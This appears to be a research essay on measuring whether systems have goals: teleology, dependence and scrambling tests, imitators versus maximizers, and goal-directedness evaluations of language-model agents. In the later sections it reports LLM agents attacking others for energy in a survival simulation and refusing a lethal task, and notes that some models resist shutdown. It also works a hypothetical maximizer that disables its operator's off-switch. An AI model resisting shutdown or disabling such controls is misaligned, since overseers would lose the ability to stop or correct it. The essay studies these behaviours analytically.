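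Self-sacrifice presents another difficulty because it does not maintain the organism. A honeybee, for example, usually dies after stinging a mammal. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, attributes most such cases to the benefit to relatives, and treats human suicide as a tragic exception. Reproduction raises the same problem, and Mossio and colleagues agree that reproductive organs do not help maintain the individual that has them.

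One reply is to treat the colony as the larger system being maintained. It produces the workers, who feed and defend it, so stinging helps to maintain it. This is reasonable for bees, but a tester who enlarges the system whenever an action harms it will never get a negative result. The tester should therefore name the system in advance, along with the goal hypothesis.

### Adding regulation

Bich later decided that closure alone was too permissive, because it might include flames, and too narrow, because it could not describe an organism that chooses among different ways of staying alive. *Organisational teleology 2.0* (Bich 2024) therefore adds regulation to the account. A cell doesn't make all its proteins all the time, or extract energy from glucose when it already has plenty. Regulatory constraints respond to conditions inside or outside the cell and adjust what other constraints do.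 For instance, enzymes called kinases switch other enzymes on or off when certain signal molecules are present.

On the revised account, closure gives an organism a goal and regulation enables it to pursue that goal actively. A flame has at most one constraint, so it has nothing to regulate itself with, and Bich concludes that it is not teleological. The three molecules fail the test too, because none of them adjusts the others to suit the circumstances. Some theorists argue that ecosystems have closure, but nobody has shown that ecosystems regulate themselves or that they could not.

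Bich also requires closure, which means that a regulator must belong to a system that produces and maintains it. A thermostat does not, so it is excluded even if it counts as a regulator.

A tester can check for regulation by changing what a cell needs. Suppose a cell breaks down glucose ten times as fast when its energy reserves are low as when they are high. The tester disables the suspected regulator but leaves the enzymes that break down glucose intact. If the cell now breaks down glucose at the same rate whatever its reserves, the regulator caused the difference. If the cell also dies sooner when its supplies fluctuate, regulation was helping to maintain it.

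### Stopping an activity

In a dependence test, based on the definition of dependence, the tester stops an activity and sees whether the structure that carries it out decays.

1. Name the system, the activity and the structure.
2. Find out how long the structure lasts without upkeep.
3. Stop the activity without damaging the structure, and wait several times that long.
4. Compare what is left with a control group in which a different activity has stopped.
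5. In further trials, stop the activity but supply its product from outside.

The result can be expressed as

D = 1 − (share intact with the activity stopped ÷ share intact in the control group).

In the simplified cell, the tester could use a drug to stop the enzymes from making lipids. If the cell is a closed system, the membrane should deteriorate, the ribosomes should lose their ingredients, and the cell should stop replacing the enzymes. Suppose 9 percent of the enzymes are intact at the end, compared with 90 percent in the control group. Then D = 1 − 0.09/0.90 = 0.9. If the tester adds ready-made lipids and 81 percent stay intact, D falls to 0.1. The second result shows that the enzymes decayed for lack of lipids, not because the drug destroyed them directly.

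The result depends on how long the tester waits after production stops. If an enzyme has a half-life of 10 hours, 93 percent of it will remain after one hour, but only 3 percent after 50 hours. A tester who watched for an hour might conclude that the cell's activity made no difference to the enzyme.

A system can also compensate for the loss of a part that has a function. Mossio and colleagues contrast the heart, which people need to survive, with the eyes. Someone who goes blind can survive by finding new ways to get food and move around. The eyes still had a function, because the person's earlier way of living depended on them. A tester should therefore record how the system reorganizes itself as well as whether it survives.

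The test also has to run in the other direction, or it will give oxygen a function.

| | Does the body fail without it? | Does it decay without the body? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heart | Yes | Yes |
| Eyes | No, but the body has to reorganize its activity | Yes |
| Oxygen | Yes | No |

### Scrambling what a system knows

A flame passes the dependence test because it goes out if cooled enough to stop the burning. In 2018, Artemy Kolchinsky and David Wolpert proposed a measure based on a system's knowledge of its surroundings, which most people would not expect a flame to have. By "knowledge" they mean only a statistical match between the state of the system and the state of its environment. Their method is to destroy this match and record how much viability the system loses.

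They define viability as the negative of entropy, so for a large group of similar systems,

V = Σ p(x) × log₂ p(x),

where p(x) is the share of systems in state x after some period. V is at its highest, zero, if all the systems are in one state, and it falls as they scatter over many. The idea is that organisms survive by staying within a narrow range of states, while dead ones drift out of it. The tester calculates V once under normal conditions. For the second run, the tester pairs each system at random with the surroundings of another. Each internal state and each environment is as common as before, but they no longer match. The value of the information is

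ΔV = V(normal) − V(scrambled).

In a simple hypothetical example, animals remember whether food lies in the left or right chamber, with each side equally likely. Their memory is correct 90 percent of the time. Those that find the food survive and are all in the same state, while the rest die and are spread evenly over 1,024 other states. Normally 90 percent survive, so V is −1.47 bits. After scrambling, the memories are right half the time, so 50 percent survive and V falls to −6 bits. The memory therefore preserves 4.53 bits of viability. Since it contains 0.53 bits of information about the food, each bit of information preserves about 8.5 bits of viability.

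Kolchinsky and Wolpert also scramble only some of the information, to find the smallest amount that must stay intact for viability to remain normal. If the animals also remember the color of each chamber's door, and just as many survive when that memory is scrambled, the memory doesn't help them survive.

A ball in a bowl of honey gets a ΔV of zero, since it ends up at the bottom whatever surroundings it is paired with. A flame can get a nonzero ΔV if the tester counts its position as part of its state. Flames burn where there are wicks, and random pairing puts some of them in empty air, where they go out. As with MEG, the score depends on which variables are used, so the tester should choose them beforehand.

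A high score on the scrambling test also does not show that the system maintains itself. A toy robot might score high because it needs information about its charger's location, even though its owner built it and replaces its worn parts. The two tests work better together because the dependence test checks whether the system's activity maintains its structure, while scrambling checks whether information about the surroundings helps it.

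### Do algorithms have purposes of their own?

Jaeger argues that algorithms can only mimic agency. An organism sets its own goals because it manufactures itself, and its first goal is to keep doing so. An algorithm gets its instructions, data and computing environment from people, so he thinks its goals always come from outside, however indirectly. On his view, even a language model that seems to choose its tasks is carrying out its designers' task of completing text.

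He also notes that engineers keep software separate from hardware so that one machine can run many programs, and that a program does not build the machine it runs on. In a cell, by contrast, the machinery that reads the genes consists partly of proteins that those genes encode.

An algorithm's goals come from outside it, but that is not a strong reason to deny that they are its own. An animal's basic drives were also shaped before it existed, by natural selection among its ancestors. The point about hardware is stronger because it concerns what the system does now. Jaeger also concludes that algorithms are extremely unlikely to achieve general intelligence, but their lack of self-maintenance does not establish that, since a program might solve any problem people gave it and still do nothing to maintain itself.

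Jaeger concedes that programmers can simulate networks that produce themselves, including programs that rewrite their own rules, but he thinks such a simulation would still leave out the physical side of life. A defender of artificial purposes could cite the biologist Francisco Varela, whom García-Valdecasas quotes as saying that "living" should describe a process and not its materials. On that view, a simulated loop might count as self-maintaining. But the loop has to include whatever keeps the process going, and a simulation depends on a computer that the simulated cells do not repair.

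*From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* (2026) takes the opposite position from Jaeger's, arguing that AI agents can have "synthetic teleology" if they generate, evaluate and revise their own goals. The signs of purpose it proposes include coherent goals and recovery after a disruption. A tester could apply the dependence test to such a goal by preventing the agent from reviewing it during a long task. If the goal then drifts or disappears, the reviewing was maintaining it. But the program would keep running with another goal or none, so the agent would be maintaining its goal without maintaining itself.

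Artificial purposes may also be possible without loosening the definition. Montévil and Mossio's conditions don't mention chemistry, so a factory in which robots repaired one another, and made the machines that made their parts, could in principle satisfy them. Mossio and Bich accept that any system with closure would have a purpose of its own, though they expect such a system would have to be complex enough to be borderline biological.

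### Applying the tests to language models

Existing language models fail the dependence test in its direct form. If nobody sends a model requests for a month, its weights, the stored numbers that determine its behavior, will not change. Scrambling gives a similar result. If a tester shuffled the messages sent to copies of a chatbot so that each user got an answer to somebody else's question, the answers would be useless, but the copies would keep running.

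A model may still depend on its own work, because the company would eventually delete one that lost its customers and earned nothing. Montévil and Mossio discuss a comparable loop in a group of people, some of whom hunt while others cook. The members depend on one another, but presumably not directly enough for closure in the strict sense. A model's dependence on its own work is even less direct, because it runs through customers, managers and technicians.

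The 2009 account lets more effects count as functions. Mossio and colleagues suggest that the sound of a heartbeat might have a secondary function, since doctors use it to make diagnoses that help keep patients and their hearts alive. By that reasoning, a model's answers could have a function in the company that runs it. The self-maintaining system would then be the company, with the model as one of its parts.

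An AI agent can seem to pass this test because of a deletion rule that people impose. Suppose an agent rents its own server with money it earns, and the server's owner deletes its files when the rent stops. The agent will be gone soon after it stops working, but people can attach such a rule to anything. Promising to erase a chess program when it loses doesn't give the program an interest in its own survival. The agent's fate depends on a rule it doesn't produce, just as the water cycle depends on a slope it doesn't produce. The tester should therefore suspend the rule and see whether the files still decay. They would last at least until the disk wore out, and the agent would have to replace the disk to maintain itself as a cell does all the time.

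### Agents that have to gather energy

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), Atsushi Masumori and Takashi Ikegami applied a rule of this kind to language models. Their agents consumed energy in a simulated world and died when it ran out. The agents could gather energy, share it, reproduce or attack one another. The researchers had not explicitly programmed them to survive.

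The agents shared energy and reproduced when it was abundant, but when it was scarce, agents running on several models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, killed others for it. Under extreme scarcity, the attack rate in the strongest models was more than 80 percent. In another experiment, the agents had instructions to fetch treasure, and compliance fell from 100 percent to 33 percent when the path led through lethal poison.

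The attacks are hard to interpret because energy is useful for almost anything an agent might do in that world. The refusals are more informative. Staying behind guaranteed failure, so an agent that cared only about the treasure would lose nothing by trying to cross the poison. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that training on large amounts of text has given the models survival-oriented rules of thumb. This is plausible, and the results also fit an agent that copies how people and fictional characters behave in danger.

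A researcher could add a scrambling test by giving each agent another agent's view of where the energy is. If survival fell from 80 percent to 30 percent, for example, the agents would have been using what they saw to stay alive. But the dependence test would still be negative, because gathering energy keeps an agent alive in the simulation but does nothing to maintain the language model that chooses its moves. An agent that stops gathering energy dies under the simulation's rules, while the model remains intact on its server and can immediately play another agent.

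### Staying on as a means

Researchers have also found that some language models resist being shut down. This resistance need not involve self-maintenance, because staying switched on is useful for many other goals.

Suppose a maximizer gets one point for each report it fetches. It can fetch one a day for 100 days, but its operator plans to switch it off after day 10. It could prevent this by spending the first two days disabling the switch. It would then fetch 98 reports instead of 10, so it disables the switch.

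The operator then offers to replace the maximizer with a new program that fetches two reports a day, if the maximizer lets itself be deleted after day 10. The total would then be 10 + 90 × 2 = 190 reports, compared with 98 if it stayed, so the maximizer accepts. It was protecting itself only to get reports. A maximizer whose utility function gave 200 points for its own survival would refuse, since staying would be worth 98 + 200 = 298 points. This second maximizer would value survival for its own sake, but it would still not maintain itself in the organizational sense.

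To see why, a tester can stop all of either program's activity and remove every threat to it, so that nobody intends to switch it off and technicians look after the computer. After a month, the program is unchanged, because neither fetching reports nor guarding the switch was preserving its files. An actively growing bacterium, however, will fall apart if its metabolism stops, even in a warm dish with plenty of food and no enemies. It also does not need to represent its own survival or calculate what it could achieve by staying alive.

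Accepting the offer of a successor is evidence that a system preserves itself as a means to something else, and refusing it is evidence that the system values its own survival. Only the month of inactivity shows whether the system has to work to exist.

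## Which tests separate imitators from maximizers

As long as nothing unusual happens, an imitator of a competent demonstrator can behave exactly like a maximizer with the demonstrator's goal. So offering a system a successor, or leaving it idle for a month, does not show whether it chooses actions for their results or copies them from someone who does.

### When the scores have to be equal

Call the set of familiar situations F, the demonstrator's policy π_D and the demonstrator's utility function U. For every situation *s* in F,

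imitator: π_I(*a* | *s*) = π_D(*a* | *s*)

maximizer: π_M(*a* | *s*) = 1 if *a* has the highest expected U, and 0 otherwise.

If the demonstrator always takes the single best action in F, the two policies are identical there. As long as neither system leaves F, they produce the same records of behavior with the same probabilities. A tester calculates MEG, persistence, plasticity and the rate of false starts from such records, so both systems get the same scores. More trials in F or a better formula would not separate them.

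The definition doesn't specify what the imitator does outside F. It might repeat what the demonstrator did in the most similar familiar situation, or work out what the demonstrator would do in the new one. An imitator that predicted the demonstrator perfectly everywhere would differ from the maximizer only where the demonstrator fails to maximize U. If the demonstrator never failed, no behavioral test could separate the two. A useful test therefore needs a situation in which the imitator's best attempt to copy the demonstrator is worse than another available action.

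MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG measures how well a goal predicts behavior only in the situations the tester samples. They suggest that true goals may be the ones that still predict behavior after the situation changes.

### A dial from copying to pursuing

One can describe the systems between the two extremes with a dial, *b*, that tilts an imitator's policy π₀ toward actions with higher utility:

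π_b(*a* | *s*) = π₀(*a* | *s*) × e^(*b* × U(*a*, *s*)) ÷ Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. At *b* = 0 the system is a pure imitator. Reward training with a KL penalty aims for this policy, as it did for the copying neighbor, and *b* is 1/β. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, gives a short proof. For any policy *q*, one can rearrange the definition of KL to get

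expected U − KL(*q* ‖ π₀)/*b* = [ln Z − KL(*q* ‖ π_b)]/*b*.

The left side is the objective to maximize in training. On the right, only the last KL term depends on *q*. That term is never negative and is zero only when *q* is π_b, so π_b is the best policy. Dymetman notes that control theorists had found this form by 2007 and that researchers working on language models largely rediscovered it.

Suppose a new route to a goal takes 4 steps and the old one takes 8. The imitator takes the new route 10 percent of the time. Give the new route a utility of 1 and the old one 0. The probability of the new route is then

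0.1 × e^*b* ÷ (0.1 × e^*b* + 0.9),

which is 45 percent at *b* = 2 and 94 percent at *b* = 5. Not every score registers the change.

| Score at the fork | *b* = 0 | *b* = 2 | *b* = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of trials on the new route | 10% | 45% | 94% |
| MEG | 0.37 | 0.005 | 0.47 |
| MEG, negative if worse than chance | −0.37 | −0.005 | 0.47 |
| MEG, with the imitator as the baseline | 0 | 0.41 | 1.96 |
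| Persistence, for the first move | −0.80 | −0.10 | 0.89 |
| Plasticity, from median path length | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Fall in use of the new route after devaluation | 0 points | 35 points | 84 points |
| Dependence on its own activity | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ordinary MEG falls almost to zero as the system starts to favor the goal, because a system that takes each route about half the time looks random. Plasticity does not change between *b* = 0 and *b* = 2, because the median trip still takes 8 steps. The version of MEG in the fourth row compares the goal hypothesis with the imitator's own probabilities instead of with a coin toss. It is zero for a pure imitator and rises steadily with *b*, which is what a tester wants here, but it requires a copy of the imitator. A tester who has one can also estimate *b* directly by subtracting the imitator's log odds of taking the new route from the system's.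 If the system takes the new route in 45 of 100 trials, the estimate is 2.0, give or take 0.2.

The devaluation row applies only if the system recalculates its choice when the utilities change. A system trained to *b* = 5 might instead have stored "take the new route 94 percent of the time" as a habit, in which case making the routes equally valuable would have no effect. The dial describes how often a system acts as a maximizer would, not how it arrives at those actions.

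*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) goes further and treats the tilted policy as an updated prediction. In this view, the original model is a prior belief about what text to produce, and the reward is evidence that changes it. The fork shows why this is possible. Suppose every trip on the new route succeeds and 13.5 percent of trips on the old one do. Of 1,000 trips by the imitator, 100 take the new route and succeed, while 900 take the old one and about 122 succeed. Someone who copied only the successful trips, without ever comparing the two routes, would take the new route 100 times in 222, or 45 percent of the time, which matches the policy at *b* = 2.

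Raising *b* without limit doesn't always produce a maximizer either. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the policy concentrates on the best actions among those the original policy could already take. If the imitator took the new route once in a million trips, *b* would have to reach 13.8 before the system took it half the time. If the imitator never took it, no value of *b* would be enough. A tester also can't simply read *b* off the training settings. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training early, so a system trained without a penalty may still be close to its starting point.

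### Five systems in one small world

An invented grid world illustrates how the tests work together. It has columns A to E and rows 1 to 3, with row 1 at the top. A robot starts on A2, a berry lies on E2, and a barrier fills C2. A green lamp means the berry is good, and a red one means it is poisonous. A good berry adds 1 point, a poisonous one subtracts 1 point, and each move subtracts 0.1. The lamp was always green for the demonstrator, who always went up to A1, along the top row to E1 and down to the berry, which takes the minimum of 6 moves.

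Five programs can control the robot:

- The lookup table stores the demonstrator's move for each exact combination of position, map and lamp it has seen. Otherwise it stays put.
- The action copier considers only its position. It repeats the demonstrator's move on that square, or on the nearest square the demonstrator visited.
- The goal copier has inferred that the demonstrator wanted the berry in as few moves as possible, and it plans accordingly.
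- The planner knows the points and what the lamp means, and it chooses the plan that earns the most.
- The regulator tries to hold the scent of the berry at a strength of 10. The scent is 10 at the berry and drops by 1 with each step away through open squares.

When moves are equally good, the last three prefer up, then right, then down.

| Test | Lookup table | Action copier | Goal copier | Planner | Regulator |
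| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar trial | 6 moves (stored) | 6 moves (copied) | 6 moves (shortest way) | 6 moves (best plan) | 6 moves (follows scent) |
| Push: start on D3 | Stays (no entry) | Stuck on E3 (copies "right," then "down") | 2 moves (plans again) | 2 moves (plans again) | 2 moves (follows scent) |
| Block the route: barrier on C1 too | Stays (no entry) | Stuck on B1 (keeps trying to go right) | 6 moves (uses bottom row) | 6 moves (uses bottom row) | 6 moves (scent leads around) |
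| Remove the obstacle on C2 | Stays (no entry) | 6 moves (old route) | 4 moves (sees shortcut) | 4 moves (sees shortcut) | 4 moves (scent leads through) |
| Move the berry to C3 | Stays (no entry) | Goes to E2 (old route) | 3 moves (wants berry) | 3 moves (wants points) | 3 moves (scent has moved) |
| False start: no berry | Stays (no entry) | Goes to E2 (old route) | Stays (nothing to reach) | Stays (moving costs points) | Stays (no scent) |
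| Break the link: a drone will bring a berry anyway | Stays (no entry) | 6 moves (ignores drone) | Waits (fewest moves) | Waits (saves points) | 6 moves (ignores drone) |
| Change the value: red lamp | Stays (no entry) | Eats poison (ignores lamp) | Eats poison (never saw red) | Stays (berry costs points) | Eats poison (same scent) |
| Control: blue lamp, which means nothing | Stays (no entry) | 6 moves (ignores lamp) | 6 moves (still wants berry) | 6 moves (only red matters) | 6 moves (same scent) |
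| Offer more: bigger berry, scent of 12 | Stays (no entry) | 6 moves (old route) | 6 moves (wants berry) | 6 moves (more points) | Stops on D1 (scent is 10) |
| Self-maintenance: no activity for a month | Intact (files don't decay) | Intact (same) | Intact (same) | Intact (same) | Intact (same) |

In the familiar trial, all five get perfect persistence and plasticity scores. Pushing the robot, changing the barriers or moving the berry exposes the lookup table and the action copier. None of these changes exposes the regulator, which has no map and compares no plans but can follow the scent around the barrier. Only the last three changes to what the berry offers (the drone, the red lamp and the bigger berry) separate it from the planner.

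The lookup table seems to respond correctly to the missing berry, the drone and the red lamp, but the blue lamp control shows that it does nothing whenever anything changes. Without that control, a tester might have concluded that it acted to avoid poison.

The red lamp is the only change that separates the goal copier from the planner, and it does so because they differ in what they know. If the demonstrator had stayed home on a few red-lamp days, the goal copier could have learned to do the same. Its other results also depend on a lucky guess, since "get to the berry" and "get to E2" explain the demonstrations equally well. If it had guessed E2, it would have walked past the moved berry. Although the goal copier learned by watching, it chooses moves for their results, so it behaves as a maximizer of whatever goal it inferred. A system's training history therefore doesn't settle whether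 it is an imitator or a maximizer.

The hardest imitator to detect would be one that correctly predicted what the demonstrator would do in every new situation. It would ignore the berry on red-lamp days if the demonstrator would. To expose it, the tester needs to know the demonstrator's weaknesses. Suppose the demonstrator irrationally dislikes the bottom row and gives up when a barrier closes the top one. The perfect imitator also gives up, while a planner given only the points takes the bottom row and gets the berry. For a system that imitates people, the corresponding tests are tasks on which people reliably make a mistake that the system could avoid.

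### How large a lookup table would have to be

The lookup table failed because it had only six entries. With enough entries, it could have matched the planner on every row about behavior. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block used this kind of possibility to argue against the view that intelligence is a matter of behavior alone. He argued that two systems could be alike in everything they do and would do, yet process information differently. His example was a machine that stores sensible replies for every possible conversation up to some length. A later reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, holds that the nature of the machine's linguistic behavior, not its inner processes, shows that it lacks intelligence.

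The usual practical objection is that such a table would be impossibly large. In the grid world, each of the 15 squares can be open or blocked, so there are 32,768 possible maps. With 15 positions for the robot, 16 possibilities for the berry (one for each square, plus no berry) and two lamp colors, a full table needs up to 15.7 million entries. Each extra square at least doubles that number. On a 10-by-10 grid, the barriers alone can form about 10^30 patterns, while the planner's program would hardly need to change. If the right move also depends on what happened earlier, the table grows exponentially with the length of the trial.

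Block's argument needs only a logically possible machine, so this does not refute it. But testers deal with machines that someone has built. Someone also has to fill in the lookup table's entries, and if a planner did that, the planning took place before the test.

A tester can exploit the size problem by drawing trials at random after the system is finished. If a table covers a share *f* of the possible situations and fails in the rest, it passes *n* random trials with probability *f*^*n*. A table with a million of the 15.7 million entries would pass ten trials about once in a trillion attempts. Even one covering 90 percent of situations would pass fifty trials only 0.5 percent of the time. A fixed, published set of trials doesn't provide this protection, because a table needs entries only for those trials.

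*robust finite policies are nontrivially structured* presents a related theorem about lookup-table policies, which it defines as a finite list of responses plus one default action for everything else. As the world grows, more tasks fall outside the list, so the number of tasks the policy completes can grow no faster than if it always took the default action. If the table handles 1,000 tasks perfectly and its default works for 1 percent of the others, it succeeds at 11 percent of 10,000 tasks but only 1.1 percent of a million.

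A finite machine whose success grows faster than any default allows must therefore sort unlimited numbers of inputs into at least two groups that lead to different actions. The proof shows that it needs a separate loop among its internal states for each of these two groups. This requirement rules out a bare table but very little else, since the rule "go right if the berry is to the right, otherwise go left" also meets it. The essay describes this structure as far from what an agent would need.

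### Competence and world models

A stronger theorem concerns systems that can pursue many goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that such a system's policy must contain a predictive model of its world. By a world model they mean an estimate of the probability that an action in one state leads to another state. (People also use the term for video generators and learned simulators, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) observes.)

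The theorem assumes a world with finitely many states, fixed probabilities and at least two actions, in which the system can get from any state to any other. The system sees the exact state and chooses without randomness. It also accepts goals as instructions, including sequences of up to *n* subgoals, where *n* is more than 1. For every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Anyone who can query its policy can then recover each transition probability P with an error of at most

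√[2P(1 − P) ÷ ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))].

For example, if stepping right from an icy square works 70 percent of the time and δ is 0.1, the largest possible error is 0.10 for goals with 50 subgoals and 0.02 for goals with 1,000.

In the proof, the tester offers the system bets. The system must attempt the icy step ten times and choose between two goals: succeeding at most *k* times or more than *k* times. Its first action reveals its choice. A perfectly competent system prefers "more than *k*" up to *k* = 6, where that goal has a 65 percent chance, and switches at *k* = 7, where the chance falls to 38 percent. From the switch, the tester can infer that the step works between about 65 and 74 percent of the time. With 100 attempts, the range narrows to 69.4 to 70.4 percent.

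An agent whose goals concern only the next state need not have a model. Richens and colleagues prove that even optimal behavior by such an agent gives no information about the transition probabilities. They also tested their method on agents in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the recovered models were still fairly accurate on average and improved as the agents mastered longer goals.

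Later work relaxes the assumptions:

- Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to systems that act partly at random and to worlds they cannot fully see. He also shows that a much smaller set of goals is enough.
- Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires good performance only on average. He stresses that a system has to represent only the distinctions that its tasks test.
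- Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, prove that a memoryless system that falls short of optimal must do arbitrarily badly on some sufficiently long goal. They therefore check one transition at a time. For the icy step with 50 subgoals, their bound is about 0.04 instead of 0.10. But their published procedure takes the true probability as an input, so it can confirm that a system knows a transition but cannot discover the probability for a tester who doesn't know it.

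None of these results separates imitators from maximizers. A lookup table with an entry for every goal could satisfy the assumptions, and so could an imitator that responded to every instruction as a versatile person would. Richens and colleagues state that their theorem proves that the policy encodes a model, but not that the system uses the model to plan.

The same point applies to systems with one goal. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) consider a world with *n* states and *m* actions about which the observer initially knows nothing. Learning the optimal policy for a single reward gives the observer exactly *n* log₂ *m* bits of information about that world. For 15 states and 4 actions, this is 30 bits, although fully describing the world would take 840 independent probabilities. A perfect copy of the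 policy carries the same 30 bits, whether or not the copier knows what the policy is for.

If a system succeeds at long, varied goals, the theorem does let a tester reject the idea that the system knows nothing about how its world works. This is more than the cyberneticists established. A well-known 1970 theorem by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby is supposed to show that every good regulator must be a model of what it regulates. Richens and colleagues object that it shows only that the regulator's policy is deterministic under certain conditions. A regulator with such a policy could do the same thing in every state.

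### The agent structure problem

A broader question, which researchers call the agent structure problem, is whether behavior that reliably steers the world toward some outcome implies an internal structure suited to doing so. *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (Wentworth, 2022) describes the theorem they hope to prove, which is that a system that steers distant parts of the world into a small range of states very probably contains a world model and a search process.

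*Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (Altair, 2024) adds a representation of values to the list. The planning part proposes candidate actions, the world model predicts their outcomes, and the values determine which outcome the system prefers. Altair's plan for a theorem is to imagine running every possible policy in every world of some large class, discard the policies that perform poorly, and ask what the remaining ones have in common.

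Two kinds of policy could survive without any such structure. One relies on a trick that may work in every world if the worlds are too simple. For example, a robot that keeps its hand on the left wall gets through any maze without loops. Altair therefore wants a diverse class of worlds. The other is a giant lookup table, which Altair would exclude by limiting the length of a policy's description or by adding worlds for which the table has no entries. Altair hopes that longer runs, higher performance and shorter descriptions together force a policy to have more agent structure.

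This was a research plan and lacked definitions precise enough to state a conjecture. Altair would find a disproof just as exciting, which would be a policy that performs robustly with no agent structure. The regulator in the grid world shows what such a policy might look like. It succeeded on many different maps because a scent in its surroundings already encoded the shortest route. A theorem would have to exclude environments that already encode the plan, or allow robust behavior to depend on structure outside the system.

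Structure matters to a tester because it helps predict what a system will do. *Behavior versus structure* raises the concern that a system that behaves like an agent on some inputs may not do so on others, whereas a system with agent structure would do so generally. But even a proof that agent-like behavior implies agent structure would not separate imitators from maximizers. The goal copier has all three of Altair's parts, and so would an imitator that predicted its demonstrator by planning as the demonstrator does.

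### Self-maintenance is a separate question

The self-maintenance test does not help to separate imitators from maximizers. In the grid world, it gave the same result for all five programs, which included both kinds. Systems that do maintain themselves can also be of either kind. For example, a traveler's body maintains itself whether the traveler imitates the local people by eating whatever they eat or compares every dish on the menu.

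Moving the berry to C3 would separate the action copier from the goal copier whether or not the robot needed berries to keep running. If it did need them, the action copier would stop running and the goal copier would survive, but this would only make the result more visible. If someone released thousands of copiers into a world where the berry sometimes moved, most of the survivors would be ones that responded to its position. The regulator would be among them, so survival would not show that the survivors planned.

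### What inspection of internals could add

Looking inside a system could help when its behavior gives no evidence. *Unsuccessful agents* argues that a real utility-maximizing program is still an agent in a world where it cannot achieve anything. If barriers completely surround the berry, the planner stays on A2, just as the lookup table does, but an inspector could see that the planner had considered several routes and rejected them. A comment on *Goal-directedness* similarly argues that whether a zebra swimming across a river is pursuing the far bank shouldn't depend on whether a crocodile catches it.

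The most informative way to inspect a system is to change something inside it and watch the result. Suppose the tester leaves the berry on E2 but overwrites the planner's stored location for it with C3. The planner and the goal copier walk to C3. The action copier has no stored location to overwrite, and its route stays the same. The regulator stops two steps short of the berry if the tester lowers its set point from 10 to 8. These trials separate the systems without visibly changing the world. That would be useful for testing advanced AI systems, since the unfamiliar situations that matter most may be too dangerous to create.

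Such an experiment requires finding the right variable first. Probes of raw weights have failed at much simpler tasks, and a probe can pick up information that the system does not use, in which case altering it changes nothing. Researchers often say that a system has a world model if it responds to such internal changes as though the world had changed. Richens and colleagues object that assuming the system will respond competently comes close to assuming the model that the test is meant to find. But they accept that probes may find knowledge that a poor planner fails to show in its behavior.

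MacDermott and colleagues propose combining the two approaches by calculating MEG for utility functions that take a network's internal activity as input. This could reveal a goal about something the tester never thought to record. In 2024, they judged that reverse-engineering a network's algorithms was still at an early stage and that behavioral tests were more practical for the time being.

An imitator may plan too, so to identify a maximizer, the inspector would have to find out how the system uses its plan as well as whether it has one. If the top row and the barrier on C2 are both closed, a perfect imitator of the demonstrator who dislikes the bottom row might work out the route to the berry, predict that the demonstrator would refuse to take it, and stay where it is. A maximizer would work out the same route and take it.

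## Results from language-model agents

Language-model agents are hard to classify as imitators or maximizers because their training mixes text prediction with reward for outputs that human evaluators prefer. The user also gives the agent a goal in the prompt. When an agent asked for a cheap flight books one, it might be choosing it for its price, repeating behavior that earned reward in training, or imitating how people in its training text respond to such a request.

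The goal in the prompt is also less secure than a goal in a person's memory. Natangelo (2025), in *The Narrative Continuity Test*, notes that these models keep no information between calls. At each turn, the surrounding software resends the conversation and the model works out its objective again. Tests of an agent's persistence therefore partly measure what the software sends.

### Unused skills

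In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Tom Everitt and colleagues separate a lack of effort from a lack of skill by defining goal-directedness as the propensity to use whatever capabilities one has to achieve a given goal. Their score is

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of skills − random result).

A score of 1 means the model used its skills fully, and 0 means it did no better than chance. A score above 1 means the tester underestimated its skills.

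The tasks involve simulated blocks between 5 and 10 centimeters high. In the information-gathering task, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 percent of the block's height. With one reading each of a 9-centimeter and a 10-centimeter block, the model would identify the taller one 77 percent of the time. Averaging four readings of each would raise that to 93 percent.

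The researchers test a model's measuring ability separately by asking it to estimate the height of a single block and recording its errors. They then simulate the tower task 10,000 times. Each simulation adds recorded errors to the true heights and picks the two blocks that seem tallest. The average height of these towers is the predicted result if the model fully uses its skills.

Suppose the blocks are 6, 8 and 10 centimeters high. The possible two-block towers are 14, 16 and 18 centimeters high, so random choice averages 16. If the simulation predicts an average of 17.8 and the model actually averages 17.2, its score is 1.2 ÷ 1.8, or 0.67. A model that was worse at measuring, with a predicted average of 17.2, would score 1 for building the same towers.

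There were three other tasks:

- **Cognitive effort.** The model knows the heights and has to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. The relevant skills are thinking of arrangements, calculating their heights and picking the best.
- **Plan and execute.** The model also has to build the towers. Each action has a 20 percent chance of turning into a random one, and each reply from the environment has a 20 percent chance of including an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.
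- **Combined.** The model does all of this without knowing the heights in advance.

The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each combination of task and number of blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness, but even they seemed to fall slightly short on the two tasks that required measuring. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro's output included a note that it should probably take more readings, but it then built a poor tower using a single reading of each block.

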